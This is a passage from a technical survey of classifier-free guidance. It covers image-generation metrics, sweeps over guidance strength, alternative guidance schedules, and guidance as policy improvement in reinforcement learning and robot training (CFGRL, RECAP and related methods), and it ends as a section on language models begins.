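and runs from 1 to the number of classes. It is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images as a whole cover many classes. A generator that produced one perfect picture per class, over and over, would get a nearly perfect score. Guidance favours images that are easy to classify, so it raises this score almost by design, as Ho and Salimans acknowledge.

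The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt. It measures how closely the image matches the prompt but not variety, and it is a poor guide to how real a picture looks. Recall and the Vendi score both measure variety. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct images a set contains, so a set of ten scores 1 if the images are identical and 10 if they are unrelated, regardless of their quality.

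*Guidance Matters* (2026) finds that preference models such as HPSv2 and ImageReward favour strong guidance even after it has damaged the image. With Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and a prompt for an astronaut on a horse, HPSv2 rose from 31.5 at w = 5.5 to 32.2 at 10 and 32.6 at 15, and stayed there at 20, although the picture had begun to deteriorate. People tend to prefer vivid colours, which strong guidance produces, so a model trained on their choices can give oversaturated images high scores. On a larger set of prompts, every measure tested except PickScore and the aesthetic predictor kept favouring stronger guidance up to w = 20.

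Preference models are biased towards attractive faces as well as by colour. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) shows that they rate an attractive face higher despite visible artefacts.

### What sweeps find

Ho and Salimans ran the first large sweep, on ImageNet. The table converts their scale to w.

| w | FID, 64 × 64 pixels | Inception Score, 64 × 64 | FID, 128 × 128 pixels | Inception Score, 128 × 128 |
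|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 54 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 93 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 21.03 | 226 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260 | 21.53 | 421 |

FID is best with very little guidance, at w = 1.1 or 1.3, while the Inception Score keeps rising to the end of the range. If the network were exact, plain conditional sampling (w = 1) would reproduce the real distribution and give the lowest FID. Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest in *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* that a little guidance corrects errors in the learned denoiser. But constant guidance did not improve FID on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where their unguided model scored 2.44 and the best setting they found, w = 1.01, scored 2.45.

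Newer class-conditional models follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues varied the guidance weight w on two ImageNet generators at 512 by 512 pixels and got the lowest FID at w = 1.5 for DiT-XL/2 and w = 1.4 for EDM2-S.

Text-to-image generators usually run at much higher guidance strengths. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (Pokle, Doucet and colleagues, 2026) treats w = 8.5 as the standard setting. In the paper's 1.05-billion-parameter model, raising w from 1 to 8.5 improved the CLIP score from 0.279 to 0.306 and the aesthetic rating from 4.84 to 5.31, but worsened FID from 24.3 to 31.1. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that recall and the Vendi score both fall in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as w rises from 3.5 to 7.5.

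### Adherence, variety and artefacts

Adherence improves quickly at first as guidance gets stronger, then levels off. In the larger of Ho and Salimans's models, raising w from 1 to 2 added 216 points to the Inception Score, while raising it from 3 to 5 added only 44. Strong guidance can even reduce adherence in individual pictures. Chen and colleagues show cases where strong guidance in the early steps produced an incorrect structure that the later steps kept.

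Stronger guidance makes samples less varied, at a rate that depends on the prompt. In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) generated pictures with the text-to-image model FLUX.2 Klein 4B. Without guidance, the samples for each prompt differed in layout, light, pose and style. At w = 6.25, a recommended strength for this model, every picture of a corgi in space showed it in the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy, but pictures of houses still showed different buildings at w = 13. Ho and Salimans warn that this loss of variety can be harmful when the training data already underrepresent some groups.

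Artefacts appear because guidance can push the estimate beyond the range of real images. Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours at w = 4. In an extreme case, Metzer and colleagues used DiT-XL/2 to generate a hook at w = 7 and got a nearly blank picture in which 98% of the pixels were saturated towards white. Starting from the same noise, a method that varies the guidance strength during sampling produced a recognisable metal hook, so at least some artefacts can be avoided without losing adherence.

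### The best possible trade

Metzer and colleagues calculate how much of the trade-off no sampler could avoid. For any distribution q of outputs, they define two quantities relative to plain conditional sampling:

alignment gain = E_q[log p(y | z)] − E_{p(z | y)}[log p(y | z)]

perception cost = KL(q ‖ p(z | y))

The gain from guidance is the rise in the condition's average log-probability under the model's own implicit classifier, and the drawback is how far the outputs move from the model's ordinary conditional distribution.

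The tilted distribution provably has the highest expected log p(y | z) of any distribution with the same KL divergence from plain conditional sampling, because it is the only maximiser of expected log p(y | z) minus a penalty on that divergence. This limit applies to every sampler, schedule and fine-tuned version of the model, as long as both quantities are defined by the original model.

Each further gain also costs more. As w rises, the tilt's gain grows at a rate equal to the variance of log p(y | z) across its outputs, and its cost grows at w − 1 times that rate. One more unit of gain therefore costs w − 1 units of divergence. The price is zero at w = 1 and rises steadily from there. The three-output example shows the effect:

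| Change in w | Extra gain | Extra cost | Cost per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.5 |

Metzer and colleagues measure lost variety by the KL divergence from the tilt to the whole data distribution, and prove that guidance increases this divergence by exactly the gain plus the cost. In the example, it rises by 0.29 + 0.12 = 0.41 from w = 1 to w = 2, from 0.34 to 0.75. Across 100 ImageNet classes, those that lost more variety by this measure also tended to lose more by the Vendi score. The rank correlations were 0.75 to 0.79 for the ideal tilt and 0.46 to 0.53 for the real sampler.

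The name "perception cost" is slightly misleading, because the quantity measures distance from the model's usual output, whether or not that output is good. If a model often draws broken hands, moving away from its usual output may improve the pictures. The gain also depends on the implicit classifier, which in a reward-conditioned model shares the rater's errors. Metzer and colleagues did check both quantities against outside references. The alignment score classified held-out real images with up to 91% accuracy, and for each condition, the cost ranked guidance strengths in the same order as a distance measured by a separate image network.

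### How far standard guidance falls short

Because guided sampling misses the tilt, it pays more than this minimum cost. For the random sampler, Metzer and colleagues show that the cost of the whole sampling path is

½ · (w − 1)² · I

where I is the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions, accumulated along the path. The sampler computes both predictions anyway, so measuring this cost takes almost no extra work. But the path cost can exceed the cost of the finished images, since different paths can lead to the same image. The team therefore also estimated how much of it could come from the paths alone.

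For zebras generated by DiT-XL/2 at w = 3, the finished images had a KL divergence of at least 10.1 nats from the usual outputs (nats are the unit when using natural logarithms). The tilt with the same gain would have a divergence of 3.9 nats. A distribution limited to a fraction f of the usual outputs has a divergence of −log f, so 3.9 nats is equivalent to keeping one usual output in 50, and 10.1 nats to keeping one in 24,000. At w = 5, the divergences were at least 43 nats for the sampler and 11 for the tilt.

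The sampler fell short of the frontier for all ten ImageNet classes tested at guidance strengths up to w = 3, and for both text prompts tested on FLUX.2 Klein 4B. At w = 5, the estimates for volcanoes, coral reefs and football helmets were too uncertain to show that the finished images themselves were off the frontier. The analysis assumes exact denoisers, which no trained model has.

The tradeoff varies with the request. Guidance greatly improved alignment for goldfish with little loss of quality or diversity, but improved it little for coral reefs, however large the loss. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, alignment was easier to improve for unusual prompts such as "a dog in space" than for ordinary ones such as "a dog", perhaps because unguided samples for unusual prompts leave more room for improvement.

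### Guiding only at middle noise levels

Interval guidance applies a strength above 1 only in the middle of sampling and uses plain conditional sampling (w = 1) before and after. Early steps settle the layout and late steps add detail, so strong guidance reduces the variety of layouts when applied early and the variety of details when applied late. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) derives both effects and confirms them in experiments. Interval guidance also takes less computation than guiding every step, because plain conditional sampling doesn't use the unconditional branch.

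Interval guidance applies guidance during only part of the sampling process, which allows a higher strength during that part. On EDM2-S, Chen and colleagues found that interval guidance at w = 2.1 gave a lower FID than the best constant strength (4.81 against 5.27), higher recall (0.747 against 0.717) and slightly higher classification accuracy (89.6% against 88.6%). On DiT-XL/2, it lowered FID from 5.79 to 5.33 and also raised recall and classification accuracy.

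### Removing the part of the update that raises contrast

Adaptive projected guidance (APG) targets oversaturation. Let D₁ be the conditional denoiser's output and Δ its difference from the unconditional output. APG splits Δ into a part parallel to D₁ and a part perpendicular to it:

guided estimate = D₁ + (w − 1) · (Δ_perpendicular + η · Δ_parallel)

Setting η to 1 gives ordinary guidance, and APG uses a smaller value. The parallel part of the guidance update adds a multiple of the picture to itself, which mostly pushes its values away from the middle of the range and so raises contrast and saturation. The perpendicular part changes the content.

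Metzer and colleagues compared APG with ordinary guidance at equal cost. On three FLUX.2 prompts, APG's alignment gain was about 20% to 30% larger, and its pictures were less saturated. On six ImageNet classes with DiT-XL/2, APG's gain ranged from 15% smaller (volcanoes) to 19% larger (hourglasses), and was about 5% larger on average.

In the *Guidance Matters* tests, however, APG was the only method that failed to match standard guidance. The paper notes that many measures penalise APG because they give higher scores to highly saturated images. APG is designed to reduce saturation, so its low scores are weak evidence against it.

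### Learning the strength

Galashov and colleagues trained a small network to set the guidance strength from the condition and the noise level, leaving the image generator unchanged. In training, they add a lot of noise to a real image and remove part of it with one guided step. They then compare the result with the same image noised directly to that lower level. The network learns the strength that makes the two match most closely.

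On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, FID was 4.46 without guidance, 2.40 with the best constant strength, 2.11 with interval guidance and 1.99 with the learned weights. Learned weights that depended only on the noise level reached 2.07, so most of the improvement over constant guidance came from varying the strength with the noise level rather than adapting it to the class.

With text prompts, the learned weights lowered FID from 31.2 at a constant w = 8.5 to 18.0, but they also lowered the CLIP score, a measure of prompt adherence, from 0.306 to 0.295. Adding the CLIP score to the training objective brought the score back to 0.306 but raised FID to 28.4, so most of the FID improvement disappeared when prompt adherence was equal. Galashov and colleagues warn that training on the reward alone could lead to reward hacking, so they kept the matching objective as well.

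Pokle and colleagues replaced the image-by-image comparison with an adversarial one. A second network learns to distinguish guided samples from real images with noise added, and the guidance network learns to make them harder to tell apart. The guidance network also receives summary statistics of the current noisy sample, and its training again includes a CLIP reward. The table shows results for the 1.05-billion-parameter model.

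| Guidance | FID | CLIP score | Aesthetic rating | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (w = 1) | 24.30 | 0.279 | 4.84 | 0.259 |
| Constant, w = 8.5 | 31.11 | 0.306 | 5.31 | 0.285 |
| Interval, w = 16 in the middle 80% | 24.95 | 0.304 | 5.31 | 0.284 |
| Learned by matching single images | 28.55 | 0.307 | 5.29 | 0.285 |
| Learned adversarially | 31.70 | 0.307 | 5.34 | 0.286 |

The adversarial schedule had the best CLIP score, aesthetic rating and HPSv2, but it only barely beat constant guidance on these metrics and had the worst FID. Pokle and colleagues attribute the higher FID to adversarial training and the CLIP reward, and note that FID often doesn't match human preferences at high guidance strengths. However, CLIP and HPSv2 scores also rise when ordinary guidance gets stronger, so such small gains aren't good evidence of better pictures.

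Interval guidance, which needs no training, kept 92% of constant guidance's CLIP gain and nearly all of its HPSv2 gain, with an FID almost as low as without guidance. Most of the FID increase under constant guidance was therefore avoidable.

### Aiming at the tilted distribution

Other methods try to make the sampler produce the tilted distribution itself. Chen and colleagues choose a target tilt and adjust the guidance strength at each step to bring the sampler's output closer to it. They use the two branches' predictions along the sampling path to estimate the divergence between the output and the target, so the optimisation needs no real images or evaluation measures. At its lowest FID, their schedule did about as well as interval guidance, with 5.29 against 5.33 on DiT-XL/2 and 4.83 against 4.81 on EDM2-S. It had slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower recall on both models.

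Gao and colleagues correct the update instead of the schedule. They multiply the probability of the whole denoising path by a reward on its final image, and show that exactly one set of denoising steps produces this distribution. Those steps depend on the expected reward of the images that the current noisy image could become, which takes too much computation to calculate exactly. Their approximation, REG, can be added to existing guidance methods, and they report that it consistently improves FID and Inception or CLIP scores.

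Another approach, CFGIG, repeatedly adds and removes noise to reduce the gap between the sampler and the tilt. *UniGuide* (Hegazy, Bagheri Shouraki and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other methods on a small and a large EDM2 model. The paper computed FID from the features of a different image network, DINOv2, so the values are much larger than those above.

| Guidance | FID, small | Recall, small | HPSv2, small | FID, large | Recall, large | HPSv2, large |
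|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 85.8 | 0.56 | 0.222 | 55.7 | 0.66 | 0.224 |
| Interval | 78.2 | 0.60 | 0.223 | 38.4 | 0.68 | 0.230 |
| CFGIG | 73.2 | 0.59 | 0.227 | 41.0 | 0.68 | 0.230 |
| UniGuide | 79.3 | 0.36 | 0.243 | 47.2 | 0.54 | 0.245 |

CFGIG had the best FID on the small model, came second to interval guidance on the large one, and clearly beat constant guidance on both. Galashov and colleagues think sampling corrections of this kind often require too much computation for large-scale use.

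In UniGuide, Hegazy and colleagues' own method, a network trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the guidance at every step. In this comparison, its reward gave equal weight to a classifier's confidence in the requested class and the variety within each group of images. UniGuide had by far the highest HPSv2 on both models but the lowest recall, so rewarding variety didn't preserve the kind of variety that recall measures.

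### Choosing a value of w

A developer who tracks only the reward while sweeping the guidance weight w will usually set it too high. Under the tilted distribution, the average log-probability of the target label never decreases as w rises, though it can level off, so the highest weight tested always appears best.

True quality can start to fall much earlier. Suppose we add a flawed output, D, to the three-output example, and it makes up 1% of the data. The reward model labels D "high" 99% of the time, but careful raters never would. The other outputs keep their relative shares and their chances of a "high" label.

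| w | Share of D | Chance of "high" from the reward model | Chance of "high" from careful raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Up to about w = 6, guidance mainly replaces A and B with C, and both chances rise. Beyond that, it mainly replaces C with D, so the reward model's score keeps improving while the outputs get worse. Choosing the strength by FID causes the opposite problem, because in the ImageNet sweeps FID was best at strengths of 1.1 to 1.5, where adherence was still rising quickly.

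A more reliable sweep takes four steps:

1. Convert the software's scale to w, and fix the sampler, the number of steps and the negative branch, since changing any of them can change the best strength.
2. At each strength, generate several images for each prompt. Measure adherence with a tool that played no part in the reward labels, such as an object detector, and measure variety among the images for the same prompt. Count saturated pixels to detect artefacts.
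3. Reject strengths with visible artefacts or too little variety. Among the rest, choose the lowest one beyond which adherence barely improves.
4. Ask people to compare the chosen setting with its neighbours on new prompts.

How much variety the samples need depends on their use. Someone who needs one good picture loses little if all the samples look alike, but generating many candidates and keeping the best helps only if the candidates differ.

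A new guidance method needs to be compared with standard guidance at equal strength. *Guidance Matters* calculates how much of a method's update points along the ordinary guidance direction, converts that into an equivalent strength w, and compares the method with standard guidance at that w. All eight methods tested won far fewer of these comparisons than they had against standard guidance at its default strength. One of the eight, which the researchers designed to be useless, blanks random words in the prompt to create an extra, weaker prediction. It raised preference scores substantially without improving the pictures.

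Even a careful sweep of guidance strengths yields only one value for all requests, whereas a learned strength can vary by class. In Galashov and colleagues' ImageNet model, the learned strength stayed at w = 1 throughout sampling for prairie chickens and was highest for paintbrushes.

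## Guidance as policy improvement in reinforcement learning and robotics

A policy gives a probability π(a | s) for each action a in the current situation s. A diffusion or flow-matching model can represent this distribution over actions just as it represents a distribution over pictures, and guidance can then favour actions that lead to high reward. But an action also affects which situations come next, so favouring the better-looking action at each step might lower the total reward. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain conditions guidance can't lower the total reward. Their method, CFGRL, uses classifier-free guidance to improve on the behaviour in a fixed set of recorded data.

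### The policy improvement theorem

Let π̂ be the original policy, usually the one that produced the data, and let A(s, a) be the advantage of an action under that policy. The new policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π̂(a | s) · f(A(s, a))

where f is any bounded function that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. The theorem states that the expected total reward of π is at least as high as that of π̂.

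The proof starts with a single situation, where multiplying by f shifts probability towards actions with a higher advantage, so the average advantage can't fall. (This is Chebyshev's sum inequality: if two quantities both rise with the same variable, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages.) Taking one action from π and then returning to π̂ is therefore at least as good as following π̂ throughout. Since this holds in every situation, we can make the same replacement at the next step, and the next, until π chooses every action. This extension from one step to all steps is a classic result in reinforcement learning.

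If f meets the conditions, then f^w does too for any w ≥ 0, so the theorem covers every guidance strength. In the earlier example, f is the chance of success. The good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while the bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the rest.

| w | Share of the good action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
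| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Plain conditioning on success reaches a reward of only 0.50, and guidance recovers almost all of the rest. Guidance doesn't help with the earlier gamble that returns 10 one time in ten, because the probability of a return of 10 falls as the advantage rises, which violates the theorem's condition.

The theorem compares each guidance strength only with the original policy, not with other strengths. Suppose an agent chooses between an exit worth 0.5 and a door that leads to two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The original policy picks the better action only 40% of the time, so under that policy the door is worth 0.4, less than the exit. If the original policy chooses the exit and the door equally often and f is exp(A), the expected reward is 0.45 for the original policy, 0.68 at w = 5 and 0.50 at w = 50. Moderate guidance corrects the choice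 behind the door, and the agent still often goes through it. Very strong guidance makes the agent take the exit almost every time, because the advantages are calculated as if the original policy will make all later choices.

The proof also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling from the product policy, and Frans and colleagues acknowledge that both are idealised. In practice, a network estimates the advantages, and guided sampling generally does not match the intended distribution.

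### One training run for every strength

With f = exp(A), the product policy is the solution of the KL-penalised reward objective with penalty coefficient β = 1/w. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a form of reward-weighted training, aims at the same policy but requires training a new network for every value of β. In Flow Q-learning, which trains the policy to maximise a learned value function, the penalty for deviating from the data is also fixed during training.

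CFGRL instead learns the original policy and the label-conditioned policy in one network and combines them only when it samples. Its training loop has four steps:

1. Draw a situation s and an action a from the data.
2. Label the action 1 if its estimated advantage is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.
3. With probability 0.1, replace the label with the null symbol.
4. Mix the action with noise and update the network with the flow-matching loss.

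To choose an action, the program starts from random numbers and takes 16 guided steps, using the label 1 in the conditional branch and the null symbol in the negative branch. The developer can test several values of w on the same network. The Decision Diffuser also used guidance, but Frans and colleagues say it is about 100 times the size of their own model.

### Results with a value function

Frans and colleagues tested this version on nine tasks from OGBench, a set of simulated mazes, ball games and object-handling problems, and on eight from Robomimic, in which simulated robot arms learn from human demonstrations. Every method used the same kind of learned value function. The team tuned each method for each task, trying five values of w for CFGRL and three to five penalty settings for the others. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over four random seeds, and the AWR results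 are for its diffusion version.

| Task | AWR | Flow Q-learning | CFGRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-large | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.0 |
| pointmaze-teleport | 35.0 | 0.8 | 49.2 |
| antmaze-large | 15.0 | 19.2 | 45.0 |
| antmaze-teleport | 5.0 | 37.5 | 19.2 |
| cube-single | 40.0 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Average of nine OGBench tasks | 27.8 | 27.1 | 36.8 |
| Average of eight Robomimic tasks | 45.6 | 38.0 | 56.3 |

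CFGRL scored best or tied for best on all eight Robomimic tasks and on five of the nine OGBench tasks. On antmaze-teleport, it succeeded about half as often as flow Q-learning. The results varied a lot between seeds. CFGRL's score of 75.0 on pointmaze-large has a standard deviation of 43.3, which is what three perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

### Results without a value function

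The second experiment replaced the advantage label with a goal. The program labeled each recorded action with a state the same episode reached later, so training needed no rewards or value function. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on a goal g multiplies the original policy by p(g | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to the goal. This chance rises with the action's advantage for reaching g, so it meets the theorem's conditions. Ordinary imitation corresponds to w = 0 and goal-conditioned imitation to w = 1.

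Frans and colleagues used w = 3 on all 24 tasks without tuning it for each one. They ran eight seeds on the 17 tasks where the policy receives exact positions and four seeds on the seven tasks where it receives camera images.

| Task | Goal-conditioned imitation (w = 1) | CFGRL (w = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-giant | 4 | 30 |
| visual-cube-single | 13 | 37 |
| visual-scene | 25 | 40 |
| antmaze-teleport | 24 | 35 |
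| pointmaze-teleport | 46 | 41 |
| visual-cube-double | 10 | 7 |
| puzzle-4x4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of 24 tasks | 16.6 | 22.2 |

Guidance raised the success rate on 17 tasks, left it unchanged on four and lowered it on three. The decreases are small compared with the variation between seeds. On pointmaze-teleport, for example, the standard deviation was 4 points without guidance and 8 with it. The theorem guarantees improvement only over w = 0, so the gains over w = 1 are an experimental finding.

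Guidance helped more when one policy chose intermediate goals and another chose the actions to reach them. With guidance on both, the average over the 17 position-based tasks rose from 27.9 to 40.6. The success rate on a medium-sized maze for a simulated humanoid rose from 23 to 64, but on pointmaze-large it fell from 75 to 57. Success generally rose with the guidance strength w, though on some tasks it declined past a certain point. Frans and colleagues suspect that the policy had moved too far from the data. The exit-and-door example suggests another possible reason, which would apply even with perfect networks.

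### The label that should make w irrelevant

The experiment with a value function uses a yes-or-no advantage label, so in theory every w above zero gives the same policy, as with a reward model that always assigns a given output the same label. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this but add that varying w could still improve performance in practice. They kept the yes-or-no label for its simplicity and note that a different function would make the ideal policy depend on w.

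A likely explanation is that guidance tilts noisy actions instead of finished ones, which pushes samples towards the edge of the positive examples. Suppose a robot has to push a drawer shut and most recorded pushes were too weak. The positive examples are then the harder pushes, and guidance makes the robot push harder still. This helps if the best push is harder than most of the positive examples, but overshoots if it is only slightly harder than average. The theorem gives no guarantee in either case, because the samples no longer come from the product policy. The goal-conditioned version avoids this problem in theory, because the chance of reaching a goal can take any value between 0 and 1.

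### RECAP on real robots

All of CFGRL's tests were in simulation. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a closely related method to real robots. The π∗0.6 model takes camera images and a written instruction and generates short sequences of arm movements by flow matching. Its training method, RECAP, repeats three stages: the robot attempts a task, a value function learns from the attempts, and the policy trains on actions labelled by that value function.

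People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every time step, with a large penalty for failure, so the value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success. To estimate an action's advantage, the program compares predictions 50 steps apart. If the value function predicts 300 remaining steps and then 230, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, and the advantage is +20.

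The program compares the advantage with a threshold and adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. Condition dropout hides this text in 30% of training examples. The developers set the threshold separately for each task. In pre-training, about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive, and in later rounds about 40% of the robot's own attempts did. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the early policy was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%.

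During some attempts, an expert takes control to correct a mistake. RECAP labels all these corrections positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always make good corrections, though they also note that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality.

The team tested RECAP on espresso making, box assembly and laundry folding. After practice on the robot, the model had more than twice as many successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry as it did when fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and roughly half the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. Two rounds of practice, each with 300 attempts and no human corrections, raised successes per hour by 50% for T-shirts and shorts. For box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

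In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt so that the collar faced up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this result to practice without human intervention, but an appendix lists more than 600 correction episodes for the same experiment.

The company also ran the robots for long periods. Amin and colleagues report 13 hours of continuous espresso making, and the accompanying announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), adds runs with 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a new home and 59 boxes in a chocolate factory. These runs show endurance but include no comparison with another method.

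### Comparison with PPO and advantage-weighted regression

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other ways of using the same robot data, on T-shirts and shorts only. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower policies. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage while limiting the size of each step, needed such a tight limit to remain stable that it didn't perform well. RECAP had by far the most successes per hour.

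The comparison favours AWR and PPO in one respect, because their data included attempts collected while running RECAP. But PPO normally collects fresh data after every few updates, which was impractical on real robots. AWR and PPO also started from a model pre-trained without advantage labels, while RECAP started from one pre-trained with them, so part of the gap may come from the pre-training. The result is stronger evidence that RECAP is practical for large robot models than that labelling beats weighting in general.

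Independent evidence on RECAP is limited. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compared its own method, which deliberately collects recoveries from mistakes, with an open-source reproduction of RECAP's learning stage. It used a reproduction because the official code was unavailable when the paper was submitted. It concludes that the results don't show either method to be better overall.

### Moving the threshold instead of raising w

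Amin and colleagues use w = 1 by default, which is plain conditioning on "Advantage: positive", and raise the threshold to make the policy more selective. They report that high guidance strengths pushed actions towards the limits of what the model had learned and could make the robot's movements overly aggressive. Guidance also acts only on the flow-matching part of the model, not on the part that generates text and discrete action tokens. They found it easier to get good results with the threshold and added moderate guidance (w = 1.5 to 2.5) where it was useful.

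If advantages are normally distributed, the top 40% of actions average 0.97 standard deviations above the mean and the top 10% average 1.75. Raising the threshold therefore selects better actions, and the policy still imitates the data instead of extrapolating past it. But a higher threshold leaves fewer positive examples and requires retraining, whereas w can be changed at any time.

RECAP's label is also binary, but in theory w still matters somewhat, because the same action in the same situation can get different labels. The advantage estimate behind each label depends on what happened over the next 50 steps, which is partly luck.

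The company's next model relied more on guidance. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) labeled each training episode with its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. To run the robot, they conditioned the model on the labels for a fast episode of quality 5 without mistakes. For difficult manual tasks, they also applied guidance to these labels, at strengths that correspond to w = 2.3, 2.7 and 3.2 in the formula as printed.

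This single model roughly matched the separate RECAP-trained models on the tasks they shared, and had more successes per hour on varied laundry and box building. Part of this success came from RECAP, because the training data included attempts by the RECAP models. Versions trained without the labels, or without the robots' own attempts, did worse on every task. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of guidance from the effect of the labels.

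### A more informative reward

RECAP's reward counts time steps and failures, so its value function mainly learns how far along a task appears to be, and it may give similar values to a secure grasp and a slipping one. *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) replaces the constant reward of −1 per time step with one based on how unfamiliar the scene looks. A vision network converts each camera image into a vector. The reward decreases with the vector's average distance from those of the 10 nearest images in the original training data.

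A robot could score well on this reward by doing nothing in a familiar scene, so DistAL keeps the large penalty for failure. The rest of the procedure resembles RECAP, with 30% of actions labelled positive. The table compares the two rewards on a simulated benchmark and two real tasks, in percent.

| Training | Simulation, overall | Unplugging a network cable | Removing a pen lid |
|---|---|---|---|
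| Original policy | 75.1 | 46 | 42 |
| Success-or-failure reward | 77.2 | 72 | 48 |
| DistAL | 78.4 | 87 | 52 |

Most of the gain came from the advantage labels, regardless of which reward produced them. Fine-tuning on successful attempts alone scored 74.8 in simulation, no better than the original policy. O'Mahoney and Havoutis consider the simulated difference between the two rewards small compared with the variation between their three seeds, and they treat the pen-lid results as a tie. The 15-point gap on the cable task is a little under two standard errors with 50 attempts per method. But the gap fits their explanation, because a cable left in its socket is easy to see, while a lid slipping from the gripper often isn't.

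Advantage labels also hurt performance in simulation. With a changed object layout, the success rate fell from 77.8 to 64.0 under either reward, and with reworded instructions it fell from 76.6 to about 65. Both changes alter the correct action but leave the scene looking familiar, which may explain why neither reward helped.

### Steering away from failed attempts

CFGRL and RECAP learn from bad actions but never use them as the negative branch. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) train one action generator on successes and another on the robot's own failures. Both share the same vision and language network, so the second generator adds only 13% to the model's size. At each denoising step, the guided velocity is

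v = v_success − λ · v_failure, with λ = α · (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two predictions. The weight on v_success stays at 1, so the weights don't add up to one and λ has no exact equivalent in w.

Varying the guidance strength λ addresses a problem with labelling whole episodes. A robot that drops a cup may have reached for it well, but the failure generator learns the reach along with the drop. λ stays close to zero while the two generators agree, leaving the reach unaffected, and grows when they diverge, strengthening the push away from failure. RECAP handles the same problem during training by labelling each action separately.

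In the ManiSkill simulator, the team tested five tasks with 150 attempts each.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 56.0 |
| With corrected failures added to the training data | 70.0 |
| With fixed guidance away from failure (λ = 0.05) | 74.0 |
| With adaptive guidance (α = 1) | 80.3 |

The corrected examples accounted for more of the improvement than guidance did. Too much guidance removed the benefit of using it. On a task of lifting a peg upright, the success rate was 80.0 without guidance, 86.7 at λ = 0.05 and 78.0 at λ = 0.2.

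A test on a real robot arm isolates the effect of guidance better, because the same trained model ran with and without it. Guidance raised the success rate for picking up a yellow cube from 50% to 92%, with 50 attempts in each condition. This was one simple task, but paired tests on two simulated tasks also found improvements that are unlikely to be due to chance. Evaluating both generators increased the computing time per action step by about a third.

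Zheng and colleagues also tried a single generator with "success" or "failure" written in its instruction. It averaged 66.0 on the five simulated tasks, below the 70.0 of the two-generator model without guidance. They argue that separate generators keep failed actions from affecting what the model learns about success. Frans and colleagues found the opposite in CFGRL, where a shared network performed and extrapolated better than separate ones. The amount and timing of the labelled data may explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues added their text labels to an existing model with a few thousand simulated episodes, while CFGRL and π0.7 were trained with labels from the start or on far more varied data.

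Guidance can also combine policies that differ in purpose rather than success. *CFG-Policy* (2026) applies it to one policy that explores and another that exploits what the agent already knows, and improves one of them through new interaction with the environment. CFGRL, by contrast, learns only from recorded data, so it can't discover actions missing from that data.

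## Language models and other discrete sequences

In a language model, guidance acts on the probabilities of the next token. The program runs the model twice on the text so far, once with the condition and once without it, and combines the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities:

log q(token) = w · log p(token | text, y) + (1 − w) · log p(token | text) + constant

The constant makes the new probabilities add up to one. The program draws a token from q, appends it to the text and repeats both runs.

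Suppose the condition is a polite reply and the model is choosing among three words.

| Next word | With the condition | Without it | Guided, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| thanks | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| okay | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| whatever | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

For "thanks", the calculation gives 0.6² / 0.3 = 1.2, or 0.82 after dividing by the total. The same arithmetic can promote words that are unlikely with or without the condition. A fourth word with a probability of 1% with the condition and 0.01% without it would get 0.01² / 0.0001 = 1, almost as much as "thanks". Some programs therefore apply guidance only to tokens that are reasonably likely before guidance.

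### Guiding an ordinary language model

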